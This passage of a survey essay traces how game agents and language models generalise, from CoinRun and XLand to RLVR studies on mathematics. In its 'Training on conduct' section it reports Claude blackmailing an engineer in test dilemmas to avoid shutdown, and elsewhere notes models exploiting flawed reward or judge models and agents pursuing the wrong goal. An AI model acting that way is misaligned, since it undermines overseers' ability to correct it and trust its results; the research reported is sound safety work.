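"Goal" here describes behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might fit the same behaviour. But they checked one alternative for CoinRun, that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. When they made this wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

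*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that methods for improving generalisation could make this failure worse, because an agent that plans better pursues the wrong goal more effectively. An employer may also take longer to notice an agent that does the wrong job competently than one that does nothing sensible.

### How self-play narrows experience

In self-play, the agent's own policy determines which situations it meets. These are varied at first, because the copies of the agent make all sorts of mistakes. But once both sides learn to avoid a line of play, the positions it leads to largely disappear from training. If such a position goes from appearing in one game in 1,000 to one in a million, a million games provide about one example of it instead of 1,000. Training then does little to improve how the agent handles the position, since even the worst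 play there would barely change its training score.

The positions that disappear may be good ones. If the agent underrates a strong plan, its copies will rarely try it, so the agent will rarely lose to it. KataGo's weakness fits this pattern. OpenAI randomised its games and DeepMind trained exploiters to counter this narrowing.

### Would enough variety solve the problem?

These agents may simply have had too little variety in training, since the gap on CoinRun almost disappeared with 16,000 levels. The epistemic POMDP helps explain why more variety works. Each new context rules out some possible worlds, and once the same actions are best in all the remaining ones, the agent's uncertainty no longer matters. But this only works with enough contexts of the right kind.

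Mathematical guarantees of generalization usually assume that contexts are drawn independently from a single fixed distribution. For example, *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on this assumption to prove that two methods of learning from recorded data can find the best policy for new contexts. The assumption holds for randomly generated game levels but may fail for a firm's future clients, because markets, laws and technology change.

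The contexts also have to vary in the right ways. Langosco and colleagues' agents trained on a wide variety of CoinRun levels and still ignored the coin, because its position never changed. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent with the wrong goal can look fully trained if such levels are rare enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, training gets the agent within ε of the best possible average, and the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of the training levels. Always pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the average by at most α, so an agent that does this can still meet the training standard if α is no larger than ε. In experiments with three maze games, agents trained on random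 levels reliably learned the right goal only when α reached about 1% in one game and about 10% in the other two.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the best possible return on a level minus the agent's own return. If a mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese somewhere else, so it gets more of those mazes until it learns to go to the cheese. They prove that ideal training of this kind prevents goal misgeneralisation on any mix of the available levels. The most powerful version they tested was given the best possible return for every level, and worked even when α was 1 in 100,000. Versions that had to estimate the best return were less reliable, and one did worse than training on random levels in the most complex game.

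Even the ideal version requires developers to create the levels that matter and reward the right behaviour in them. This is easy when the task is finding cheese in a maze, but for a job, someone would have to anticipate the unusual cases and know what a good worker would do in each.

Another approach is to also train the agent on estimates of what would happen in contexts similar to the few it has trained in. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) makes these estimates by assuming that the rules change smoothly between contexts. This assumption is reasonable for gravity or friction, where a small change usually has a small effect, but less so for a contract, where adding the word "not" can reverse what the agent should do.

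## 2021 to 2025: Agents trained across many generated worlds

CoinRun agents learned to handle new levels after training on thousands of others, but each agent could still play only one game. In 2021, DeepMind tried the same approach on a larger scale. A program that generates levels can also generate goals and opponents, so an agent could train on a huge number of different games and might then play ones it had never seen.

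### XLand: generating the games as well as the levels

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space with coloured floors, ramps, cubes, pyramids and spheres. The agent sees this space in the first person and can walk around and carry objects. Each task has three parts:

- A world, meaning the layout of floors and ramps and the starting positions of objects and players. A program made small changes to existing worlds and kept those that a simple agent could solve sometimes but not too often.
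- A game, which gives each player a goal. Goals combine 212 basic statements, such as "the purple cube is on the blue floor", using "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. A player earns one point for every time step in which its goal is satisfied, up to 900 per episode.
- The other players, if any. Some do nothing or move at random, and others are agents from earlier stages of the project.

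With about 200 basic statements, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals. Most random tasks would teach an agent little, because it would either succeed already or never score at all. So before using a task, the researchers had the agent and a player that moved at random each play it ten times. The task went into training only if the agent rarely got a high score, the agent reliably did better than random moves, and random moves scored badly. In an example the researchers give, the agent must beat random moves by at least 2 points in all ten attempts and never score more than 450.

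As the agent improved, tasks that had been too hard began to pass the checks and tasks it had mastered stopped passing. The thresholds also changed during training. Several agents trained in parallel, and a weaker one could be replaced by a copy of a stronger one with slightly different thresholds. In one experiment, removing this task selection lowered the agents' 10th-percentile score, which reflects performance on their weaker tasks, by about 65%.

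DeepMind trained five generations of agents. Each new generation started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, covering 3.4 million different tasks over 200 billion time steps.

### The hand-written tasks

The final agent scored at least one point on 95% of the generated test tasks, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible even for people. But one point out of 900 is a low bar, and the test tasks came from much the same generator as the training tasks. The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide and seek. Many of these were tasks the generator would rarely or never have produced.

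With no further training, the agent scored on 36 of the 42 tasks and averaged 585 points across all of them. One of the 36 only required it to stay where it started, but others were much harder. In one, the agent had to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. An agent from the fourth generation kept lifting the ball and dropping it, which earned points only while the ball was in the air. The final agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

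The agent also had a useful tendency to experiment. In one puzzle, it had to get a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute, found an arrangement that worked and then left them alone. It did not receive its score as an input, so it had to recognise success from what it saw.

The agent never scored on the other six tasks. Three of these required it to get another player to go somewhere, for instance by leading a player that followed it. In a fourth, the agent had to bridge a wide gap to reach an object, but it fell in and could not get out. In the training worlds, the agent could escape from anywhere, so it had never had a reason to avoid getting trapped.

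On the scale of five distances, most of these tasks lie between a new level and a different game. Hide and seek was not among the training games, but the agent had often been given the goal of seeing another player who had a different goal. The agent's possible moves, the objects and the physics were also the same as in training.

### Thirty minutes of further training

The researchers then let the final agent practise some of the hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes. For comparison, they gave a new agent with random weights the same amount of practice. The table shows average scores as a percentage of 900 points. Even a perfect player would usually score below 100%, because it takes time to reach the objects.

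| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random weights, then 30 minutes of practice | 9% |
| XLand agent, no practice on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent, then 30 minutes of practice | 77% |

This is strong evidence of transfer because both agents had the same amount of practice on each new task but differed in their earlier training. On most of these tasks, the new agent never scored. The XLand agent learned to lead another player to the right floor in the easier version of a task it had failed before. But its advantage came from 200 billion steps of earlier training, 2,000 times as many as it needed for each new task. That much training is worthwhile only if one agent can reuse it on many tasks, and this experiment tested reuse only within XLand.

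### AdA: learning within an episode

Some tasks are impossible to do well at the first attempt because the agent lacks information it can only get by trying. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on such tasks. The researchers added rules to XLand under which objects can change. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might appear. The agent often can't see some or all of a task's rules.

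Each episode gives AdA several attempts at the same task, called trials, which last 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every trial, but the agent's memory doesn't. Its policy can be written as

π(action | everything observed, done and earned so far in this episode)

The weights stay fixed during the episode, but the history grows, so the same network can act differently on the second trial than on the first.

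Suppose a task has three objects, and only one of the three possible pairs produces what the agent needs. A wrong pair disappears until the next trial, so the agent gets one guess per trial. An agent that always tries the same pair is right in a third of such tasks, so it averages two successes in six trials. An agent that remembers its mistakes finds the right pair on the first, second or third trial and then keeps using it, so it averages five. Training on many such tasks therefore favors weights that make the agent explore, remember the results and act on them. RL adjusts these weights slowly, over billions of steps, but the trained agent learns much faster, using only its memory.

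This approach is called meta-RL. It fits the 2021 argument that an agent facing an uncertain task generally needs memory to act well. The type of memory also mattered. AdA uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which can use stored records of earlier moments. The agent did not adapt when the transformer was replaced with a standard recurrent network, which keeps only a running summary of the past.

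AdA's training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. Its score improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. The researchers also compared it with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. The people reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly each improved than of who played better.

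People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. This was extremely rare among the 25 billion training tasks because they varied in other ways. More variety still helped in general. Agents trained on the full pool did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks, and the difference was greater for a larger network.

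AdA's new tasks are at the third distance, altered rules. AdA had to discover what its actions did, whereas Dactyl's designers had anticipated which physical properties would differ. But AdA's rules all had the same form, in which meeting some condition makes certain objects disappear and others appear. AdA had practised discovering such rules many times.

Its learning was also temporary. When trained with up to six trials per episode, it stopped improving after about 13 trials. Training with up to 24 trials and a longer memory let it keep adapting for over 30 minutes, but its memory was still wiped at the end of each episode. An agent doing office work this way would have to relearn details such as the filing system in every new episode.

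### Gato: one network that imitates many specialists

DeepMind's Gato instead learned many kinds of tasks by imitating specialist agents. Researchers had already used RL to train specialists for many games and simulated robot tasks, and Reed and colleagues recorded what those agents did. They then trained Gato on the recordings, along with ordinary text and captioned images, to predict the specialists' actions in the same way that a language model learns to predict text. Gato therefore depended on the task-based approach, since someone had to train most of the specialists first.

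Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. However, training on so many tasks seems to have made it worse at Atari games. Gato beat the average human score on 23 of them, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44.

To test whether training on many tasks helps with a new one, the researchers removed four tasks from the training data. They pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different parts of the remaining data, then fine-tuned each one on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task. They would have preferred to put a demonstration in the prompt, as with GPT-3, but Gato's memory was too short to hold enough of one. The table compares each version with a network that had no pretraining.

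| New task | Pretrained on all other data | Pretrained on the same family of tasks | Pretrained on text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a small margin | Second best | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Close to the maximum | Close to the maximum | Some benefit |
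| Atari Boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

Pretraining on similar tasks provided much of the benefit, and adding unrelated tasks helped in only two cases. Boxing is the clearest test of the fourth distance, a different game. Although Gato's training data included dozens of other Atari games, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better at Boxing than any pretrained network. Reed and colleagues suggest that pretraining didn't help because Boxing looks too different from the other data.

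Transfer was much more successful on a real robot arm. Gato's training data had only shown the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to collect, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's fine-tuning also included some simulated demonstrations, which may have contributed to the difference. The gain was large, but the two tasks used the same robot and movements and differed mainly in the blocks' colours and shapes.

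*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from using one network for all its tasks. Later agents were trained on more varied data or built on a model that had already learned more. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent built from a language model that can also process images. It succeeded 83% of the time in a simulated object-fetching test set in scenes it had not seen, which is transfer to a new level.

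*NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that learned to imitate players from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch, which could mean a rise from 25% to 38%. The result is still better than Gato's on Boxing, and suggests that training on many games can help with a new one if the games are varied enough.

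### SIMA 2: adding a language model

DeepMind's first SIMA agent learned to follow short instructions, such as "go to the campfire", in a range of commercial 3D games. It saw the screen and used a keyboard and mouse, as a person would, so its actions had the same format in every game. But it often failed when a situation or instruction was new.

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes a successor built around Gemini, Google's language model. The team fine-tuned a small version of Gemini on gameplay, mostly recorded from people, in seven commercial games and three research environments. They mixed in some of Gemini's original training data to keep the model from losing some of its ability to reason and hold a conversation. SIMA 2 can turn a broad goal into a plan, explain what it is doing and follow instructions that include pictures. The team reports that it comes much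 closer to human performance than the first SIMA and can carry out non-trivial tasks in games it was not trained on.

It is hard to tell where this ability comes from, as two games held out from the gameplay data show. One is Minecraft, in which SIMA 2 attempted 50 kinds of task, including fighting, mining and crafting. SIMA 2 had not practised Minecraft, but the web is full of guides to it, and Gemini had learned from text and images. The team chose the game partly to see how far the agent could rely on this knowledge. Success still requires some transfer of practical skill, because a player who has read how to make a pickaxe has to find the wood and operate the menus. Unlike AdA, though, the agent does not have to discover the rules.

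The other game is ASKA, which became available in June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contains much less about it. In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village by gathering resources, making tools and directing villagers. The look, menus and mechanics are new to the agent, but the training games also involve gathering, crafting and building, and one of them, Valheim, is a Viking survival game. Both held-out games count as different games on the five-step scale, but they are much closer to the training games than Go is to chess.

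SIMA 2 improved on the first SIMA, but Gemini may not account for all of the improvement, because the training also changed. For instance, the team added Space Engineers, a game about mining and building in space. A cleaner test would give identical gameplay training to two networks, one with Gemini's pretraining and one without, and compare them on ASKA. Gemini very probably accounts for much of SIMA 2's ability to plan and to understand unfamiliar instructions, since language models already do both. Gameplay training taught SIMA 2 to control a character with a keyboard and mouse, which Gemini's pretraining had not done.

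### Worlds from a generative model

XLand could only vary what its programmers had built into it, which is why AdA had so little practice with tools. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 removes part of this restriction. It is a neural network that generates an interactive world from a written description or a starting image, updating the picture as the player moves. The SIMA Team placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic natural and urban scenes from Genie 3, although its gameplay training had taken place in video games and research environments. They found that it could act sensibly there, but they assessed this informally and did not calculate a success rate.

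A generated world does not come with a task or a score. The SIMA Team therefore used one Gemini model to propose tasks and another to judge how well SIMA 2 had done them. They then trained SIMA 2 on the experience it collected. SIMA 2 learned new skills this way in environments it had not seen before, without human demonstrations of those skills. This is further training rather than zero-shot transfer, but it greatly reduces the human work each new environment requires.

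The method depends on how accurately the judge model scores the agent, because the agent learns to do whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. It also depends on how accurately the generated world responds to actions. Both are easier to get right for walking to a campfire than for preparing a company's accounts, where a mistake may not be visible on the screen and every figure has to agree with records elsewhere.

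## 2024 to 2026: What language models carry over from training on mathematics and code

SIMA 2 learned new skills using scores from another model, and those scores could be wrong. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can often score the work by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is RL on tasks that can be scored this way. Since 2024, RLVR has made language models far better at both subjects, and researchers have studied whether it makes them better at anything else.

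### How RLVR works

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. With invented results, one round of training on this problem goes as follows:

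1. The model writes 16 separate solutions. It chooses each token partly at random, so the solutions differ. Twelve of them count the six shared numbers twice and arrive at 53, and four arrive at 47.
2. A program gives each solution 1 point if its final answer is 47 and 0 points otherwise. It does not check the reasoning.
3. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.25 here, to get the solution's advantage:

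   advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then changes the weights to make the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. GRPO limits how much a single update can change these probabilities, and usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

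If only one solution had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 had been correct, or all wrong, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way. At each step, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format, but the solutions became much longer and increasingly included checks and alternative approaches.

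### Starting from a model that already knows a lot

AlphaZero started from random weights, while R1-Zero started from a language model that could already solve about one AIME problem in six. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, so all its scores would be 0 and GRPO would have no differences between scores to learn from. RL mostly changes how the model uses knowledge from pretraining, for instance by making it check its work more often. AlphaStar is the closest precedent among the game agents because it imitated human games before it began RL.

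DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero, despite its gains in mathematics, was limited at writing and at answering open questions, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. To make a more useful model, R1, DeepSeek added training examples from other kinds of task and a further stage of RL. Part of the reward in that stage came from models that estimate which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek used these estimates only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model could learn to exploit their flaws if it trained on them for longer.

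### RL and imitation under changed rules

Developers can also train a model on worked solutions, which it learns to imitate token by token. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared this with RL, using a version of Meta's Llama that can process images. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city, giving its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules.

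The table gives scores under the changed rules, in per cent. For navigation, they are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

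RL improved all four scores, while imitation lowered them. But the model still failed about 85% of the card problems after RL, so the transfer was modest. Navigation probably collapsed because imitation had taught the model to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt said, not because the model forgot left from right. Chu and colleagues still needed a first round of imitation to make the model's answers consistent enough for RL to work.

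The quality of the examples matters too. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap between imitation and RL by filtering the examples that the model imitates.

### Does mathematics help with other subjects?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for transfer between less similar tasks. They tested more than 20 publicly available models that did well at mathematics and found that most did not carry their gains over to other subjects. Models trained with RL consistently transferred more than models trained by imitation.

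Those models also differed in size, design and data, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, and another through RL with a reward for correct final answers.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
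| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The programming result is fairly good evidence of transfer, because the score rose by 11 points after RL on mathematics alone. The CoQA result is less convincing. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on that test in 2020 without any examples, so a much newer model that scores 10 can almost certainly read the passage but answers in a form that earns few points. RL may simply have taught it to answer in a form that scores better.

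The same problem affects the researchers' summary measure, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics. A low starting score can make a relative gain very large. On a planning test called ACPBench, Huan and colleagues measured a rise from 10.7 to 65.4 after RL, a gain of over 500%. But Cheng, Huang and colleagues later scored the same base model at 54.3 in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

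Huan and colleagues also found that RL altered the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, RL mainly affected words that structure an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation also affected many words irrelevant to the task. This makes sense because RL trains a model on solutions it wrote itself, while imitation trains it on solutions it might never have written.

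### Losses outside the trained subject

Cheng and colleagues used Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B again, along with Google's Gemma-3-12B. The results were much more mixed.

| Test | Qwen, before → after RL on mathematics | Gemma, before → after RL on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
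| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen improved on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on 6, while Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10. Gemma had also gained little in mathematics, so there was less to transfer, but that does not explain why it got worse on most of the other tests. Qwen's IFEval score fell by almost 7 points, whereas Huan and colleagues had measured a slight rise with the same base model and the same source of problems. Small gains outside the trained subject evidently depend on details of the training or the test.

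Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at solving self-contained problems. Its programming improved, and its AIME score rose further, to 46.2. But its score for using software tools, which most office work requires, fell to 20.6.

Imitation again caused more losses than RL. It also taught Qwen more mathematics in this experiment, with a score of 63.0 on AIME 2024. Both models scored zero on one of the science tests after imitation. This suggests that they had stopped producing answers in a usable form, and they may have kept some of their scientific knowledge.

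Other studies from 2026 also found uneven transfer, but they differ on which subjects benefit. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training a smaller Qwen model on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its scores on logic and puzzles mostly improved only with training on those same subjects. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on one subject improved results on another in nine of twelve pairings, but mathematics was the hardest subject to improve by training on others. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports that training on mathematics raised GPQA scores by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science. Training a model to follow instructions made it worse at acting as an agent, which is a problem for paid work that needs both.

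*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared how training on different subjects changes a model's weights. The changes from mathematics and programming conflicted with those from almost every other subject. The paper suggests that base models are already so good at these two that further RL only refines a specialised skill. If so, mathematics may become less useful for training general ability as pretraining improves.

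### How one kind of practice can help and harm

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses by dividing a solution into two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. RL makes the strategies that worked in training more common, including on new tasks that resemble the training problems in the model's internal representation. Whether this helps depends on what the new task needs.

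They prove a version of this for a simplified model. If training runs to completion and the penalty for drifting is very small, the model keeps only the strategies that similar training problems supported most, in the same proportions as before.

In a hypothetical example, a model approaches a new task by calculating directly 60% of the time, trying every possibility 30% of the time and asking for missing information 10% of the time. Training on mathematics problems rewards the first two strategies equally and never the third, because these problems normally contain everything needed to solve them. After training, the shares are 67%, 33% and 0%. The model now does slightly better on new tasks that require trying every possibility, but it always fails on tasks that require asking for missing information.

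Cheng and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in real training, though it eliminates strategies less neatly. They compared 16 solutions from Qwen before and after RL for each of 240 problems, using another language model to identify the strategies. The average number of different strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used a single strategy in all 16 solutions.

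About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 solutions. Sixteen solutions are too few to tell whether RL taught new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing among them.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The dispute over whether RL adds abilities began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model's usual score, pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Yue and colleagues also gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

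pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows how the two measures can disagree.

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has almost tripled the model's normal score, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all.

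Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. Models trained with RL did better with one attempt, but their starting models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and overtook them with more. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. The starting models also assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained ones. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Imitating a stronger model did enable a model to solve more problems.

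In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that many of the base models' successes were luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand attempts with faulty reasoning may well produce the right one. When Wen and colleagues counted only solutions with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, a model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base model for up to 1,024 attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand.

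They also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, even though the program checks only the answer. They assume only that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does, which is plausible for most problems.

Luck is probably only part of the explanation. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base models usually produced at least one valid solution. The pattern also appeared in coding tasks, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

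Another reply is that the experiments stopped too early. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a small model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems from five domains. Training penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and the researchers periodically updated that copy so that the model could keep improving. Its scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but they were measured in domains included in the training and by pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, so they don't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before even with many attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides more direct evidence. On several families of programming problems, models made almost no progress for a long time and then abruptly learned to solve them, which the paper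 interprets as the discovery of new procedures.

Results from Cheng and colleagues in 2026 suggest that both sides were partly right. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen solved when allowed one attempt and when allowed 1,024.

| Test | Base model, 1 → 1,024 attempts | After RL on mathematics, 1 → 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16 → 90 | 33 → 83 |
| AIME 2025 | 12 → 77 | 24 → 83 |
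| CodeContests (programming) | 20 → 63 | 26 → 64 |
| BoxNet (a reasoning task) | 4 → 34 | 10 → 51 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the differences at 1,024 attempts are two problems in each direction. BoxNet is more interesting because it was not part of the training and the base model rarely solved it. But Cheng and colleagues' theory allows for a more modest explanation, that RL may have made a very rare strategy common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts.

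Reliability may matter more for paid work than this dispute suggests. A client will not look through 1,024 sets of floor plans to find the good one, and no program can pick it out for her. A model that succeeds on 90% of single attempts is therefore worth far more than one that succeeds on 30%, even if RL has given it no new abilities. But if RL mainly improves reliability, it will help less with work the model could hardly ever do after pretraining.

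### The proofs of 2026 and depth in one domain

The most impressive results in mathematics came after most of these experiments. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, two other central conjectures of analysis. The models found the proof on 18 October 2026, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later.

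A proof like this makes it hard to believe that the limits seen in the small models of 2025 apply to trained models in general. It does not settle the dispute over RL, because pretraining also improved quickly in 2026 and the proof does not show how much each contributed.

Proving a new theorem is also different from transfer. The five distances measure how much a task changes, and a new theorem may change very little except the difficulty. The goal is still a valid proof, and the rules of logic are the same as in an exercise. Similarly, AlphaZero became far better than humans at Go, but this did not help it play anything else. Language models can do many more kinds of tasks than AlphaZero, but the proof is not evidence that they can prepare a client's accounts.

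Skills carry over within mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that learned to find counterexamples to false statements and also improved on four standard tests of mathematical reasoning, though it had not trained on their problems. The improvement came during RL, not during the earlier imitation stage.

A model may need training in a domain to do well on its harder tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other domains helped with easier tests, such as basic programming exercises, but did little or nothing for harder ones.

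Many domains are harder to practise than mathematics. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay written before the 2026 proofs, points out that RLVR mostly rewards a model for a single answer that a program can check immediately. The essay expresses doubt that the same methods will work on tasks where feedback takes hours or days.

### Training on conduct

One of the clearest cases of transfer in 2026 involved a model's behavior and came mostly from imitation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's model Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, Claude acts as an agent with a strong goal and has a chance to pursue it unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

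The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, totaling 30 million tokens, in which it behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Including good ethical reasoning in the examples reduced it to about 3%, and training on 85 million tokens of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These are quite different from the test, because Claude has no goal of its own and takes no action. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like cases had brought little improvement outside the test.

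Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. The result also depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act, and without this step the rate was 19%. Imitation can therefore transfer well if the examples contain something that applies elsewhere. The examples in Chu and colleagues' navigation task gave the model little reason to learn more than which direction to choose.

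Most of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests let it use software tools. The researchers also changed the RL training by adding descriptions of tools to the conversations, although the users' requests did not require any, and by varying the background instructions that Claude receives before a conversation starts. This variety substantially reduced misbehaviour in the tests, much as moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels had helped agents learn to look for the coin.

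## 2025 to 2026: Language models trained on games

RLVR needs problems that a program can check, and people usually have to write or collect them. Games avoid this work because the rules determine the score, self-play supplies the opponents and programs can generate the levels. AI can now write the games as well. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a coding agent that takes a text description and writes a playable game, tasks for the player and programs that check whether the player has completed them.

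OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had most of these advantages too, but their skills did not transfer beyond the game each was trained on. A language model's skills may transfer more because it writes out its reasoning before it moves, and RL reinforces the reasoning in winning games along with the moves. In poker, a network that outputs only moves can learn to fold a weak hand, while a language model might learn to list the possible cases and compare their average results, which would also help with a mathematics problem.

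### SPIRAL: self-play in three small games

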